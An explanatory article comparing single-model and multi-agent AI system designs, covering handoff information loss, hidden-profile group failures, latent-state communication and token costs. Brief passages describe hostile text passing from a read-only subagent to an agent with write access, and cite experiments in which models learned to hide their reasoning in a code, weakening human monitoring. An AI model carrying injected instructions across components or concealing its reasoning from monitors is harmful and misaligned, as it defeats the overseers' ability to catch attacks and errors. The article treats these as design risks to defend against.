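# One model or many components: simplicity, coordination cost, capability and safety in AI system design

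## What counts as one model and what counts as several components

A developer building an AI product can give the whole task to one general-purpose model or divide it among several models and programs that pass work to one another. A chatbot that answers from what it learned in training is near the single-model end of this range, and a tool that the AI company Anthropic offers developers for coordinating dozens to hundreds of AI agents in a run is near the other. One model is simpler to build and needs no coordination. Several components can work in parallel, specialise and check one another's results, but coordinating them takes extra messages and time, and they can fail in ways that one model cannot.

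The parts of an AI system are hard to count because people use the word "model" for a trained network, the product around it and each running copy of it.

### The parts of an AI system

A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers that a computer adjusted over many examples, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote, as in older software. The most important of these numbers are the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the units of a neural network. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system that reaches the user. In its example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing and web access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev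 and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction.

By that usage, almost every product is a system with several parts, since even a plain chatbot has an interface. Comparing designs requires narrower terms. In a single-model system, one trained model working in one context does the whole task, with or without tools. In a multi-component system, two or more models, model calls or programs each do part of the task and pass on their results. A component is a part with its own inputs and outputs that engineers can test or replace separately.

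Language models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one, and developers pay by the token. At its launch in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A model's context is the text and other data it can read while it produces its next output, including the instructions, the user's messages, the files it has opened and its own earlier work. The context has a size limit and fills up as the model works. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes how every file and abandoned line of thought stays in the context during a long programming session, slowing responses and raising the cost.

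A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a search engine or a code runner, and its result goes into the model's context. An agent is a language model in a loop. It chooses an action, sees the result and continues until it finishes or reaches a limit. The scaffold is the ordinary code and prompts around the model that supply tools, memory and control flow. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), likewise describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software, and notes that a larger system may contain several sub-agents and software that orchestrates them.

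An orchestrator is an agent or program that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. A router only decides which model handles a request. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* gives the example of sending common questions to a small, cheap model and unusual ones to a more capable model.

### Weights and contexts

The number of sets of trained weights in any such system is easy to confuse with the number of separate contexts it runs.

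A thousand copies of one model share one set of weights, but each has its own context. The copies have the same abilities and may well make the same mistakes. When one copy reads a file, though, the contents are unavailable to the other 999 until a message or shared document passes them on. For most purposes in system design, then, they are a thousand separate components with the same training.

The two counts can vary independently. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the main agent can start other agents, called subagents. A developer can run a subagent on the same model or a different one, such as a more capable model for strict security reviews. Context is a separate setting. An ordinary subagent starts without the main agent's conversation, while a "fork" starts with a copy of the conversation so far and then diverges.

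A mixture-of-experts network counts as one model despite its name. Its "experts" are blocks inside a single neural network, and a small gating layer selects a few of them for each token. Developers normally train the gate and the blocks together, and the blocks have no separate contexts. The blocks also don't divide the work as a team of specialists would, and a block removed from the network could not answer a question on its own.

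One set of weights can also be used in two different systems. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public alongside Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The two products share the same underlying model but have different safeguards around it. A statement about what "the model" can do may therefore be true of only one product.

### One request through four designs

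Suppose a customer of an online shop complains that her invoice shows the wrong total. The support desk forwards the complaint to an AI system and tells it to find and fix the bug. The shop could have built that system in at least four ways.

| Design | Sets of weights | Contexts | What determines the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with tools | One | One | The model |
| Fixed pipeline | One or more | One per model call | Code that an engineer wrote beforehand |
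| Orchestrator with workers | One or more | One for the orchestrator, one for each worker | The orchestrator |
| Model with input classifier and fallback model | Three or more | One conversation, which each model reads separately | The main model, unless the classifier stops it |

A single model with tools reads the complaint, searches the code, opens files, runs the tests, changes a line and runs the tests again. Its tool calls and their results all stay in the same context, so when it writes the fix it can still read the customer's own words, the first file it opened and the two theories it discarded. Keeping all of this uses more tokens, and after forty files much of the context has nothing to do with the bug.

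In a **fixed pipeline**, an engineer sets the order of the steps in advance. One model call turns the complaint into a short bug report, another reads the report and names the suspect file, another writes the change, and an ordinary program runs the tests. Anthropic calls this prompt chaining and recommends it for tasks that split cleanly into fixed steps. Each call has an easier job, which should make the result more accurate, but the user waits longer. In the simplest version, each stage receives only what the previous stage wrote. If the customer mentioned that she had paid in Swiss francs and the bug report left this out, the call that writes the change won't have that information. If the suspect file is the wrong one, the system can go back only if the engineer programmed a way to do so.

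In an **orchestrator with workers**, a central model reads the complaint and then decides on the subtasks, so the design suits a bug whose location nobody can guess. The model might have one worker check the tax calculation, another review last month's code changes, and a third reproduce the fault. If the three run at once, they take as long as the slowest one.

According to Anthropic's documentation, the orchestrating agent in Claude Code gives an ordinary subagent a written prompt and nothing else from its own conversation, so the prompt must include any file path, error message or earlier decision the subagent needs. The subagent may read dozens of files, but it returns only its final message, which the orchestrating agent may shorten further before the user sees it. The francs could disappear at any of these points. Subagents can also start their own subagents, so Anthropic lets developers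 limit how deeply they nest, how many run at once and how much the whole query spends.

**A model with an input classifier and a fallback model.** Here, the input classifier is a model that decides which requests the main model may answer. The fallback model takes over when the classifier stops the main one. Anthropic's Fable models work this way. Suppose the wrong total comes from a security hole, and the main model is about to write code that exploits the hole to confirm it. The classifier may flag this as a cybersecurity risk. It then passes on a label for the policy area, and the blocked request goes to an older model in the same conversation, currently Claude Opus 4.8 for requests about offensive cybersecurity techniques. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* states that the checks cover files and search results as well as the user's message.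 A file in the shop's code could therefore cause the switch even though the complaint is harmless.

How much of an unfinished answer passes to the fallback model depends on whether the answer was streaming to the user word by word. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what happens when a developer has set up fallback on Anthropic's servers and a classifier stops an answer halfway. If the answer was streaming, the fallback model receives the text so far, but not the reasoning or tool calls. Otherwise, it receives none of the partial answer.

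This arrangement also makes it unclear what a test score measures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators of Fable 5 had to choose between scoring the model alone and scoring it together with its fallback. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its main index.

### The 2024 case for compound AI systems

*The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) introduced the common name for systems built from several components in early 2024. It defined a compound AI system as one that uses "multiple interacting components", including multiple calls to models, retrievers (programs that find relevant documents for a model to read) or external tools. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) traces the term to this essay and writes such a system as f(L, C, D),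 where L is the set of language models, C the set of other components and D the design that connects them. Because D is part of the definition, two teams can start from identical models and tools and still build different systems.

The 2024 definition is broader than "multi-component system" because it includes a single model with a search tool. ChatGPT Plus, one of the essay's examples, would be a single-model system if it had only a web browser and a code runner. It counts as a multi-component system because it could also call DALL-E, an image generator, which is a second trained model doing part of the task.

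The first of four reasons Zaharia and colleagues gave for the shift was the return on effort. In their illustration, the best model solves 30 percent of programming-contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise this to 35 percent. A system that samples many answers from the existing model and tests each one might reach 80 percent, and engineers can revise a system much faster than they can complete a training run. Google's AlphaCode 2 used this kind of sampling. It generated up to a million candidate programs per problem, filtered and scored them, and matched the 85th percentile of human contestants.

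The second reason was data. A model's knowledge stops where its training data stops, so current information has to come from outside. Training also exposes a model to the whole training set, so a company that wants answers based only on the files a given employee may open needs another component to enforce that. The third reason was control. Training cannot guarantee that a model will avoid a behaviour, but a separate filter can block some outputs and a retriever can supply citations. The fourth was choice over cost and quality. Code suggestions that appear as a programmer types need something cheaper than the best model, while a client might pay several dollars for a correct legal opinion that costs a few cents to generate. FrugalGPT, a router that the essay cites, matched the quality of the best single service at up to 90 percent lower cost.

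One of the essay's examples depends on the difference between weights and contexts. Google reported that its Gemini model scored 90.04 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 86.4 percent for GPT-4. The Gemini figure came from sampling 32 answers and returning the most common one if enough of them agreed. With the prompting method behind the GPT-4 figure, Gemini scored 83.7 percent. Both Gemini results used the same weights, and the procedure around them determined which company's model scored higher.

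Zaharia and colleagues expected compound systems to remain the best approach even as models improved. Nearly three years later, the prediction has held up only in part, because some of what they counted as system engineering has moved into the models. They listed chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, among the strategies researchers applied when using a model. Developers now train models to do it, as Bengio and colleagues explain. Earlier Claude models struggled with the video game Pokémon FireRed even with a scaffold of helper tools, but Anthropic reports that Fable 5 finished it from screenshots alone with a minimal scaffold. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends watching the communities that spread compound-system techniques for early signs of what frontier models will do.

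Permissions, fresh data and control have held up better as reasons for using several components, because they never depended on the model being weak. Fable 5 needs less scaffolding than its predecessors to play a game, but Anthropic added classifiers and a fallback model because Fable 5 was so capable.

### The terms of the trade

The most obvious advantage of a single model is simplicity, because there are fewer parts to build, test and understand. Systems with several components have coordination overhead, which is the extra tokens, messages, time and money needed to make the components work together. Anthropic advises developers to look for the simplest solution and add complexity only when it demonstrably improves the outcome. It says a single well-prepared model call is enough for many applications. This advice now applies to models as well as engineers. Claude Opus 5 delegates to subagents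 more readily than earlier models did, and Claude Code's standard prompt for it instructs it to start them only on request.

Neither a single model nor a system of several components is always more capable or safer. Separation can raise capability, as it did in AlphaCode 2, which tests its own candidate programs. Anthropic also finds that models generally do better on a task with several considerations when a separate call handles each. But separation can lower capability when the component that writes a fix isn't given information it needs. Experiments, rather than definitions, are needed to determine whether a team of agents outperforms a single agent with the same budget.

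The same division can make a product safer in some ways and less safe in others. A subagent that has only reading and searching tools cannot damage a file, and a separate model that screens requests tends to work better than one call that both screens and answers. But Zaharia and colleagues warned in 2024 that a chatbot with a content filter can have security risks that the model alone does not. A handoff can also carry hostile text from one component to the next. The read-only subagent may read a file that an attacker wrote and then report to an agent that can edit files and run commands. Anthropic's Claude Code scans each such report for text that imitates system instructions before the main agent reads it.

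## What is lost when one component hands work to another

When one language model hands work to another, the sender writes a message based on its own context. The scaffold copies that message into the receiver's context, usually below the receiver's own instructions, and the receiver acts on this text.

The receiver usually cannot tell when something is missing. In the online shop's fixed pipeline, a bug report that doesn't mention the Swiss francs still looks complete. The sender had to choose what to include before anyone knew what would matter, whereas a single model could reread the complaint once the tests failed.

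A message can also mention the right thing without making it clear. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding model that asks a writing model to add text to a page. The coding model has identified the mark that separates paragraphs, but its instruction is ambiguous, so the writing model puts the text in the wrong place.

### The data processing argument

Information theory has a way to state what a handoff can lose. Let Y be the correct answer to a question. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before seeing any evidence, measured in bits; a fair coin toss has one bit. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after seeing some evidence X. The mutual information between Y and X is the difference:

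I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

It is zero when X reveals nothing about Y, and equals H(Y) when X settles the matter.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply this to agents. They write C for the full context available to a single agent and M = g(C) for the message that a team's members pass on. Because the sender makes M from C and nothing else, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality gives

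I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

In words, no summary of the context can contain more information about the answer than the context does.

The same holds for errors. If a method for guessing Y from M is wrong 20 percent of the time, a person holding C can match that by writing the same message and applying the method to it. The lowest error achievable from C is therefore no higher than the lowest from M, and it may be lower, because the holder of C can also use methods that need the rest of the context.

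Suppose, for example, that the invoice total is wrong when either the customer paid in francs or the program converted the currency, but not both. Each condition has a 50% chance of being true, independently of the other.

| Customer paid in francs | Program converted the currency | Total is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

Logicians call this relation exclusive-or. An agent that has both facts can determine the answer, so I(Y;C) is one bit and the lowest possible error is zero. If the message contains only one of the facts, that the customer paid in francs, two rows of the table fit, and the total is wrong in one and right in the other. The message leaves the receiver as uncertain about the answer as before, so I(Y;M) is zero and the receiver's best guess will be wrong half the time.

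The message "exactly one of the two is true" would have been just as short and lost nothing. Brevity is therefore harmless if the sender knows what the receiver needs. The sender often doesn't know, because the need may become clear only after the receiver starts work.

### Where the argument stops applying

The inequality compares the best possible use of the context with the best possible use of the message, and a real model may fall well short of both. The number 8,633 contains all the information about its prime factors, but someone who needs the factors would find a note reading "89 and 97" more useful.

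Long inputs cause a similar problem, because models can miss a fact buried in them or follow a misleading one. Tran and Kiela represent this with a degraded context, the part of the full context C that the model effectively uses. C has at least as much information as either the degraded context or the message M, but the theorem doesn't determine which of those two has more. If a sender filters a long, noisy input well, the receiver can therefore do better than a single model that reads the original badly.

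The theorem is also of little use when every member of a team can read the original question and there is no other evidence. The notes a model writes while thinking are useful to it, but they are produced from the question and the model's weights, so they add no information in the mathematical sense. A worker that receives the question without a colleague's notes may have to redo some computation, but it has lost no information, so the inequality becomes an equality.

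Finally, the argument assumes that at least one agent holds all of C. If one agent can read only the payment records and another only the conversion log, neither can do better than chance on the invoice, but a single message between them is enough for them to get it right. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves the general result that messages cannot add information when all agents start with the same evidence, but can when the evidence is split.

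### A test on multi-hop questions

Tran and Kiela tested their prediction on questions that require a chain of facts, such as the birthplace of the director of a film that won a certain prize. They used two collections, FRAMES and the four-step questions from MuSiQue, and four models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had no search tool or documents. Each system could spend up to a set number of thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model writes while reasoning and exclude the prompt and final answer. A single agent had the whole budget for one call, and five kinds of team divided it among their workers:

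- **Sequential:** A planner splits the question into ordered steps, a worker carries out each step, and an aggregator writes the answer.
- **Subtask-parallel:** A planner splits the question into independent parts for workers to solve at the same time.
- **Parallel-roles:** Four workers see the whole question. Two try to solve it, one collects facts and one looks for pitfalls.
- **Debate:** Two workers answer, then criticise each other's answers.
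- **Ensemble:** Several workers answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and both collections.

| Thinking-token budget | Single agent | Sequential | Subtask-parallel | Parallel-roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
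| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent had the best average at budgets of 500 tokens or more, but four of the five teams beat it at 100 tokens. Tran and Kiela discount the 100-token result because so small a budget is too little for useful reasoning, but the teams may also have won because they used more tokens. Google's interface treats the budget as a guide, and the teams exceeded it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, the average reported number of thinking tokens was 281 for the Sequential team and 84 for the single agent, and the team scored 65.4 percent against the single agent's 36.8. This one combination of model and benchmark accounts for nearly half of Sequential's average lead. On Qwen and DeepSeek,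 where the researchers could enforce the limit, Sequential led by between 0.7 and 3.4 percentage points.

At larger token budgets, most of the teams nearly caught up, but they used many more tokens. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, Qwen scored 26.3 percent on FRAMES both as a single agent and as an Ensemble, but the single agent used about 1,300 thinking tokens on average and the Ensemble about 5,600. Debate was the strongest exception to the general result. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, it beat the standard single agent at every budget, by 3 to 5 points from 500 tokens upwards. Some of that gap came from the single agent stopping early. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering, it matched Debate at 2,000 tokens.

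Sequential is the closest match to a single agent, because both work through the question in order and differ mainly in the handoffs. Each worker received the original question, the plan and the earlier workers' outputs, but not their thinking, and had to report its own result succinctly. Because every worker had the question, the data processing inequality doesn't by itself explain why the team did worse. The more likely causes are that workers lacked the reasoning behind each other's results and that the aggregator was instructed not to solve the question itself.

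Tran and Kiela also read the thinking text from Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens. In 124 cases, the single agent was right and the Sequential team was wrong. In 23 of these, the correct answer appeared in the team's thinking but not in its final answer. A handoff can cause this kind of loss, but the single agent also dropped a correct answer from its own thinking in 9 of the 72 cases where only the team was right. In the other 101 cases where only the single agent was right, no worker wrote down the correct answer. The team had typically considered more people and places than the single agent and strayed from the question.

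The gap between a single model and a team may not last as models improve. With no limit on thinking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the newest model in the study, scored 49.1 percent on MuSiQue as a single model and 48.9 percent as a Sequential team.

To test the prediction about degraded contexts, Tran and Kiela damaged the text Qwen wrote while thinking, before it answered, but left the question intact. On MuSiQue, with 1,000 thinking tokens and no damage, the single agent scored 26.0 percent and the Sequential team 22.9. With 30 percent of the thinking tokens replaced by random ones, the single agent still led, 24.3 to 21.7. With 70 percent replaced, the team led, 22.5 to 20.0. Masking 70 percent of the words also gave the team a small lead, but deleting 70 percent did not.

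This supports the idea that a team can be more robust, but only under damage that no ordinary task produces. It is also weak evidence about long documents, since the experiments included none. The condition closest to a cluttered context added up to 30 irrelevant sentences on similar topics, and the single agent stayed ahead throughout.

### When each agent holds different facts

When the evidence is split between agents, their messages can add information, but the agents still have to share the right facts. Psychologists study this problem in people with hidden-profile tasks, which *Consilience* (2026) traces to work by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985. Suppose four interviewers must choose between two candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of the first, and each also knows one point in favour of the second that the others don't. Each interviewer alone prefers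 the first candidate, by three points to one, but if they pool what they know, the second wins by four to three.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test on the company's own models. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model and counted how often the right option won a majority. For comparison, it also had a single agent decide with all the facts.

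The lone agents chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents succeeded in about 85 percent of episodes, and groups of the other models in 17 to 36 percent. Four voters choosing by coin toss would reach a correct majority 31 percent of the time, since a tie doesn't count. Discussion therefore helped most of the models little or not at all, although each group had all the facts it needed.

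Lone agents scored almost perfectly, so poor reasoning about the facts can't be the main cause. According to Anthropic, agents either never mentioned the facts that only they knew, or mentioned them and gave way once the others seemed to agree with each other. To succeed, an agent has to recognise that its own information is decisive, and the others have to believe it over the apparent consensus. Making agents more trusting would be a poor remedy, because agents in another Anthropic test became less accurate when they believed a source that lied.

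Researchers disagree about whether better models will solve the problem. Anthropic found that more intelligent models succeeded more often. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduced HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. According to *Consilience*'s summary of the results, neither size nor general reasoning ability reliably predicted success across 15 models. The two findings are compatible if the ability appears only in very strong models. Mythos 5 is much newer than any model in the 2025 study, and even its groups failed about one time in seven.

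Developers can create a hidden profile without meaning to. An orchestrator that sends one worker to read the shop's payment records and another to read the code splits the evidence, and each worker will report what looks important from its side. If all the material fits in one context and one agent is allowed to read it, Anthropic's result suggests putting it there. If size or access rules prevent that, the developer has to get the workers to report facts that seem minor to them. Asking them to report everything would solve this but take a lot of work, because, as Anthropic notes, passing on context takes an agent about as much work as acting on it.

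### Passing internal states instead of text

Some researchers have tried to avoid the loss by letting models exchange their internal states. As a language model reads, each layer calculates two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The model stores these in a key-value cache and uses them to look back at the token later. In an ordinary handoff, the receiver gets the sender's words and has to build a new cache from them.

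*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LatentMAS, a method in which one agent passes the cache itself to the next. The sender reasons by feeding the output of its last layer back in as the next input at each step, without choosing a word. After a few dozen steps, the program places the sender's cache in front of the receiver's, layer by layer. Only the last agent writes text. The method needs no training, but the agents must be copies of the same model.

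Zou and colleagues report that, across nine benchmarks of mathematics, science, common sense and programming, LatentMAS raised average accuracy over a single model's by 14.6 percent with agents in sequence and 13.3 percent with specialists reporting to a summariser. Its gains over teams of the same design that exchanged text were only 2.8 and 4.6 percent. The clearer benefit over the text teams was efficiency, as LatentMAS was about four times as fast and produced 71 to 84 percent fewer output tokens. It was still often slower than one model. On a set of science questions, the largest Qwen3 model they tested took 338 seconds alone, 1,136 seconds as a LatentMAS team and 5,125 seconds as a text team.

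Cache-to-Cache, a method by Fu and colleagues, works between different models. Both models read the same question, and a small trained network converts the sender's cache and merges it into the receiver's. In their main tests, this was 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points more accurate than sending text and 2.5 times as fast on average. In one comparison, a text handoff took 1,596 milliseconds, including 1,312 for the sender to write its message, while Cache-to-Cache took 445. The receiver in these tests had only 0.6 billion parameters and got only 37 percent of the questions right on its own. Gains were smaller for larger receivers.

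A control experiment casts doubt on how much the second model contributed. The receiver's average score rose by 11 points when the sender was a different model and by about 9.5 when the sender was a copy of the receiver. Most of the improvement therefore came from the added network and its training, and little came from information that only the other model had.

Later studies found the same problem with LatentMAS. In *LatentLens*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reran it on seven benchmarks and added a condition in which the last agent saw the earlier agents' prompts but received no messages from them. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

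| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| Team prompts, no messages | 79.2 | 81.6 |
| Team with text messages | 80.6 | 83.0 |
| Team with internal-state messages | 72.9 | 64.2 |

The prompts accounted for more of the team's advantage than the text messages did, and passing internal states lowered performance, most of all in programming. On one set of coding problems, Qwen3-8B scored 26.5 percent with LatentMAS, compared with the 74.6 percent Zou and colleagues had reported. Yang and colleagues traced much of the larger model's decline to the step that converts the last layer's output into a valid input. Removing that step largely restored its performance, so a better implementation might do well. The smaller model still scored below the team without messages.

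Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether the receiver used the cache's contents by replacing the cache with one the sender had produced for a different question. On standard tests of arithmetic, science and medicine, which the receiver could solve alone, this changed the accuracy of three Qwen3 models by at most about 1.5 percentage points. On the medical questions, a blank cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while a cache from the wrong question lowered it by 0.4. The receiver needed a well-formed cache in that position, but which question it came from hardly mattered. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found a more mixed pattern. In one test on competition mathematics, messages raised accuracy by 15 points, and 8.3 of those points remained when the message belonged to another question. The test used only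 60 questions, so it is uncertain how much of the gain depended on having the right message.

The result was different when the sender had facts that the receiver lacked. Cheng and colleagues showed the sender four invented pairs of words and asked the receiver which name went with a given word. With a cache of the relevant pairs, Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions correctly. With a cache of irrelevant pairs, it got 23 to 25 percent right, roughly the same as guessing among four options. LatentMAS can therefore transmit facts, but on the standard benchmarks the sender had none that the receiver lacked. Cache-to-Cache scored about 23 percent on the same test with either cache.

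Caches are also less portable than text, which any language model can read. Cache-to-Cache needs a network trained for each pair of models. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes CacheFuse, which avoids this training by blending two models' caches directly, but the caches must have the same dimensions.

The greater drawback is that people can no longer read what the agents send one another. When Cheng and colleagues gave the receiver a cache containing another question's word pairs, about 64 percent of its answers followed the wrong pairs. An engineer could have seen at once in a text log that the names didn't match, but a cache is a large array of numbers in which the mismatch isn't visible. Zou and colleagues provide a "debug mode" that converts the internal states into text, but an engineer using it has to trust that the text includes whatever influenced the receiver.

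*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) identifies direct exchange of internal states as one way people could unintentionally lose the ability to monitor AI systems. The paper also cites experiments in which models learned to hide their reasoning in a code, so using text does not guarantee that people can monitor them. But a monitor can at least search a written message for a leaked password or an instruction to skip a test.

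## How cost and delay grow with the number of components

Every handoff between agents uses tokens and takes time, even when no information is lost, so a team's total token use and running time depend on how many handoffs its design requires and how much text each agent has to read.

### Links between agents

If each of n agents can message every other, the team has n(n−1)/2 links, because each agent has n−1 partners and each link joins two agents. If one agent leads and the others communicate only with the lead, the team has n−1 links.

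| Agents | Links if all communicate with all | Links with a single lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 999 |

Fred Brooks, who had managed development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, made the first formula famous in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project from colleagues, who stop their own work to teach them. If everyone also has to coordinate with everyone else, the coordination effort grows with the number of pairs of people.

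The analogy with AI agents holds only in part. A new copy of a model can start almost at once, and nobody has to train it. But a programmer has to learn a project mainly once, while a language model keeps nothing between calls except what is in its context, which it has to process again each time.

A lead removes most of the links between agents but has to read everything the workers send it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, describes tests in which the model coordinated more than a thousand subagents. If 999 workers each sent a report of 1,000 tokens, the reports would nearly fill the one-million-token context of Anthropic's recent models. Intermediate leads avoid this problem. A tree of 1,000 agents still has 999 links, but if no agent has more than ten subordinates, none has to read more than ten reports. A worker's finding is then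 handed off as many as three times before it reaches the top, and information can be lost each time.

### The token cost of a debate

The number of links doesn't determine how much text passes over them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the token cost of a debate in which K agents answer the same question over T rounds. Let a single answer cost c tokens for the prompt and ℓ for the answer itself. The debate takes KT calls, and from the second round on, each agent also reads the K−1 answers that the others gave in the previous round. The total is

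KT(c + ℓ) + (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ

Dividing this by the cost of one answer gives

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r = ℓ/(c + ℓ) is the answer's share of the tokens in one call. The result, k, is the number of separate answers that a single model could produce with the same tokens.

With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the debate takes 10 calls and the agents read 20 answers, each counted as half a call, so k = 20. A third round raises k to 35. If every agent receives the full history of all K answers from every earlier round, the formula becomes KT + ½K²T(T − 1)r, and k for three rounds is 52.5. Without the full history, doubling the team to ten agents would raise k for three rounds from 35 to 120.

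Debate uses fewer tokens relative to a single answer when prompts are long and answers are short. At r = 0.1, the three-round debate uses as many tokens as 19 single answers, 15 for its calls and four for the messages. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five copies of a small Llama model debated exam questions for three rounds and used 19,571 tokens per question, about as many as 22 single answers. The formula gives that figure when r is about 0.18.

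The cost in dollars also grows more slowly than the token count, because output tokens are more expensive than input tokens and a message is output only once, for its sender. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At these prices and r = 0.5, the three-round debate uses as many tokens as 35 single answers but costs as much as 22. The full-history version uses as many tokens as 52.5 single answers but costs as much as 27.5.

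### Measured costs in code review

Reviewing a code change seems suited to a team of agents because it involves checking many separate qualities, such as security, speed and naming. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 328 changes to Java programs. Every system ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

The first team, Hydra Reviewer, had 18 agents, one for each quality. Each agent drafted a comment, checked that it was on topic and cleaned it up. A final call merged the results, for a total of about 55 calls. The single agent it was compared with received all 18 sets of instructions in one prompt. In the second pair, the agents had tools for finding related code and detecting problems. The single agent could use all of them, while each agent in the team had only one detection tool and could pass control to another agent.

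| System | Tokens per review | Fully accurate comments | Comments that request a useful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra Reviewer | 47,222 | 48.6% | 89.3% |
| One agent, merged prompt | 1,610 | 55.8% | 94.7% |
| Team with tools | 35,031 | 74.9% | 79.6% |
| One agent with tools | 3,667 | 63.6% | 97.8% |

Hydra Reviewer used 29 times as many tokens as the single agent and did worse on both measures. Its average call was under 900 tokens long, so its high token use came from the number of calls. The team with tools used nearly ten times as many tokens as its counterpart. Its comments were more often free of errors, but a fifth of them contained no useful suggestion. Language models did the scoring. A newer model might narrow or widen the gaps in quality, but the gaps in token use depend more on the designs.

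Some of the tokens that a team of agents processes are text that the agents receive but never use. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (Dubey, 2026) reports that this share is 29 to 38 percent in five-agent code-review pipelines, which use 42,000 to 71,000 tokens per run. This is weak evidence, because Dubey doesn't identify the pipelines or the method of measurement. One of the paper's proofs also gives a failure probability of 0.3 percent, but the correct result from its own numbers is 20 percent.

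*Tokenomics* (Salim and Khatoonabadi, 2026) recorded every model call while ChatDev, which simulates a software company with agents in roles such as programmer and tester, built 30 small programs with GPT-5. The dialogue between programmer and reviewer took 59.4 percent of the tokens on average, and writing the first version of the code took 8.6 percent. Input made up 53.9 percent of all tokens. Salim and Khatoonabadi interpret this as evidence of a "communication tax", *AgentTaxo*'s term for tokens duplicated between agents. However, they had no single agent for comparison, and an agent that checks its own code also has to read it. At Anthropic's ratio of input to output prices, the input would be less than a fifth of the bill.

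Dividing a review can also save tokens. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) introduced a system in which ordinary code, not a model, assigns the changed files to separate model calls. The system used between a fifth and a fifteenth of the tokens that Claude Code did and scored higher on a combined measure of precision and completeness. It also scored higher than Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, while using about as many tokens. The system's own developers made the comparison, but part of the explanation applies more widely. Each call reads one file and its rules, and doesn't have to read everything that came before.

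### Re-reading and prompt caching

A single agent rereads its history at every step, so its total reading grows with roughly the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the context, an agent that takes 40 steps reads 780,000 tokens, while four agents that take ten steps each read a combined 180,000.

Model providers make re-reading cheaper through prompt caching. They store the keys and values the model calculated for a text and reuse them when a later call begins with the same text. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later read costs a tenth of the normal input price on most models. On Fable 5.2, a cached read costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal price.

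The table applies these prices to the example, leaving out instructions and output.

| Design | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 40 steps | 780,000 | $6.24 | $0.54 |
| Four agents, 10 steps each | 180,000 | $1.44 | $0.39 |

Caching lowers both bills, but it reduces the team's saving from $4.80 to $0.15. Even that saving would almost disappear if all four agents also had to open the same 5,000-token file, which a single agent would open once.

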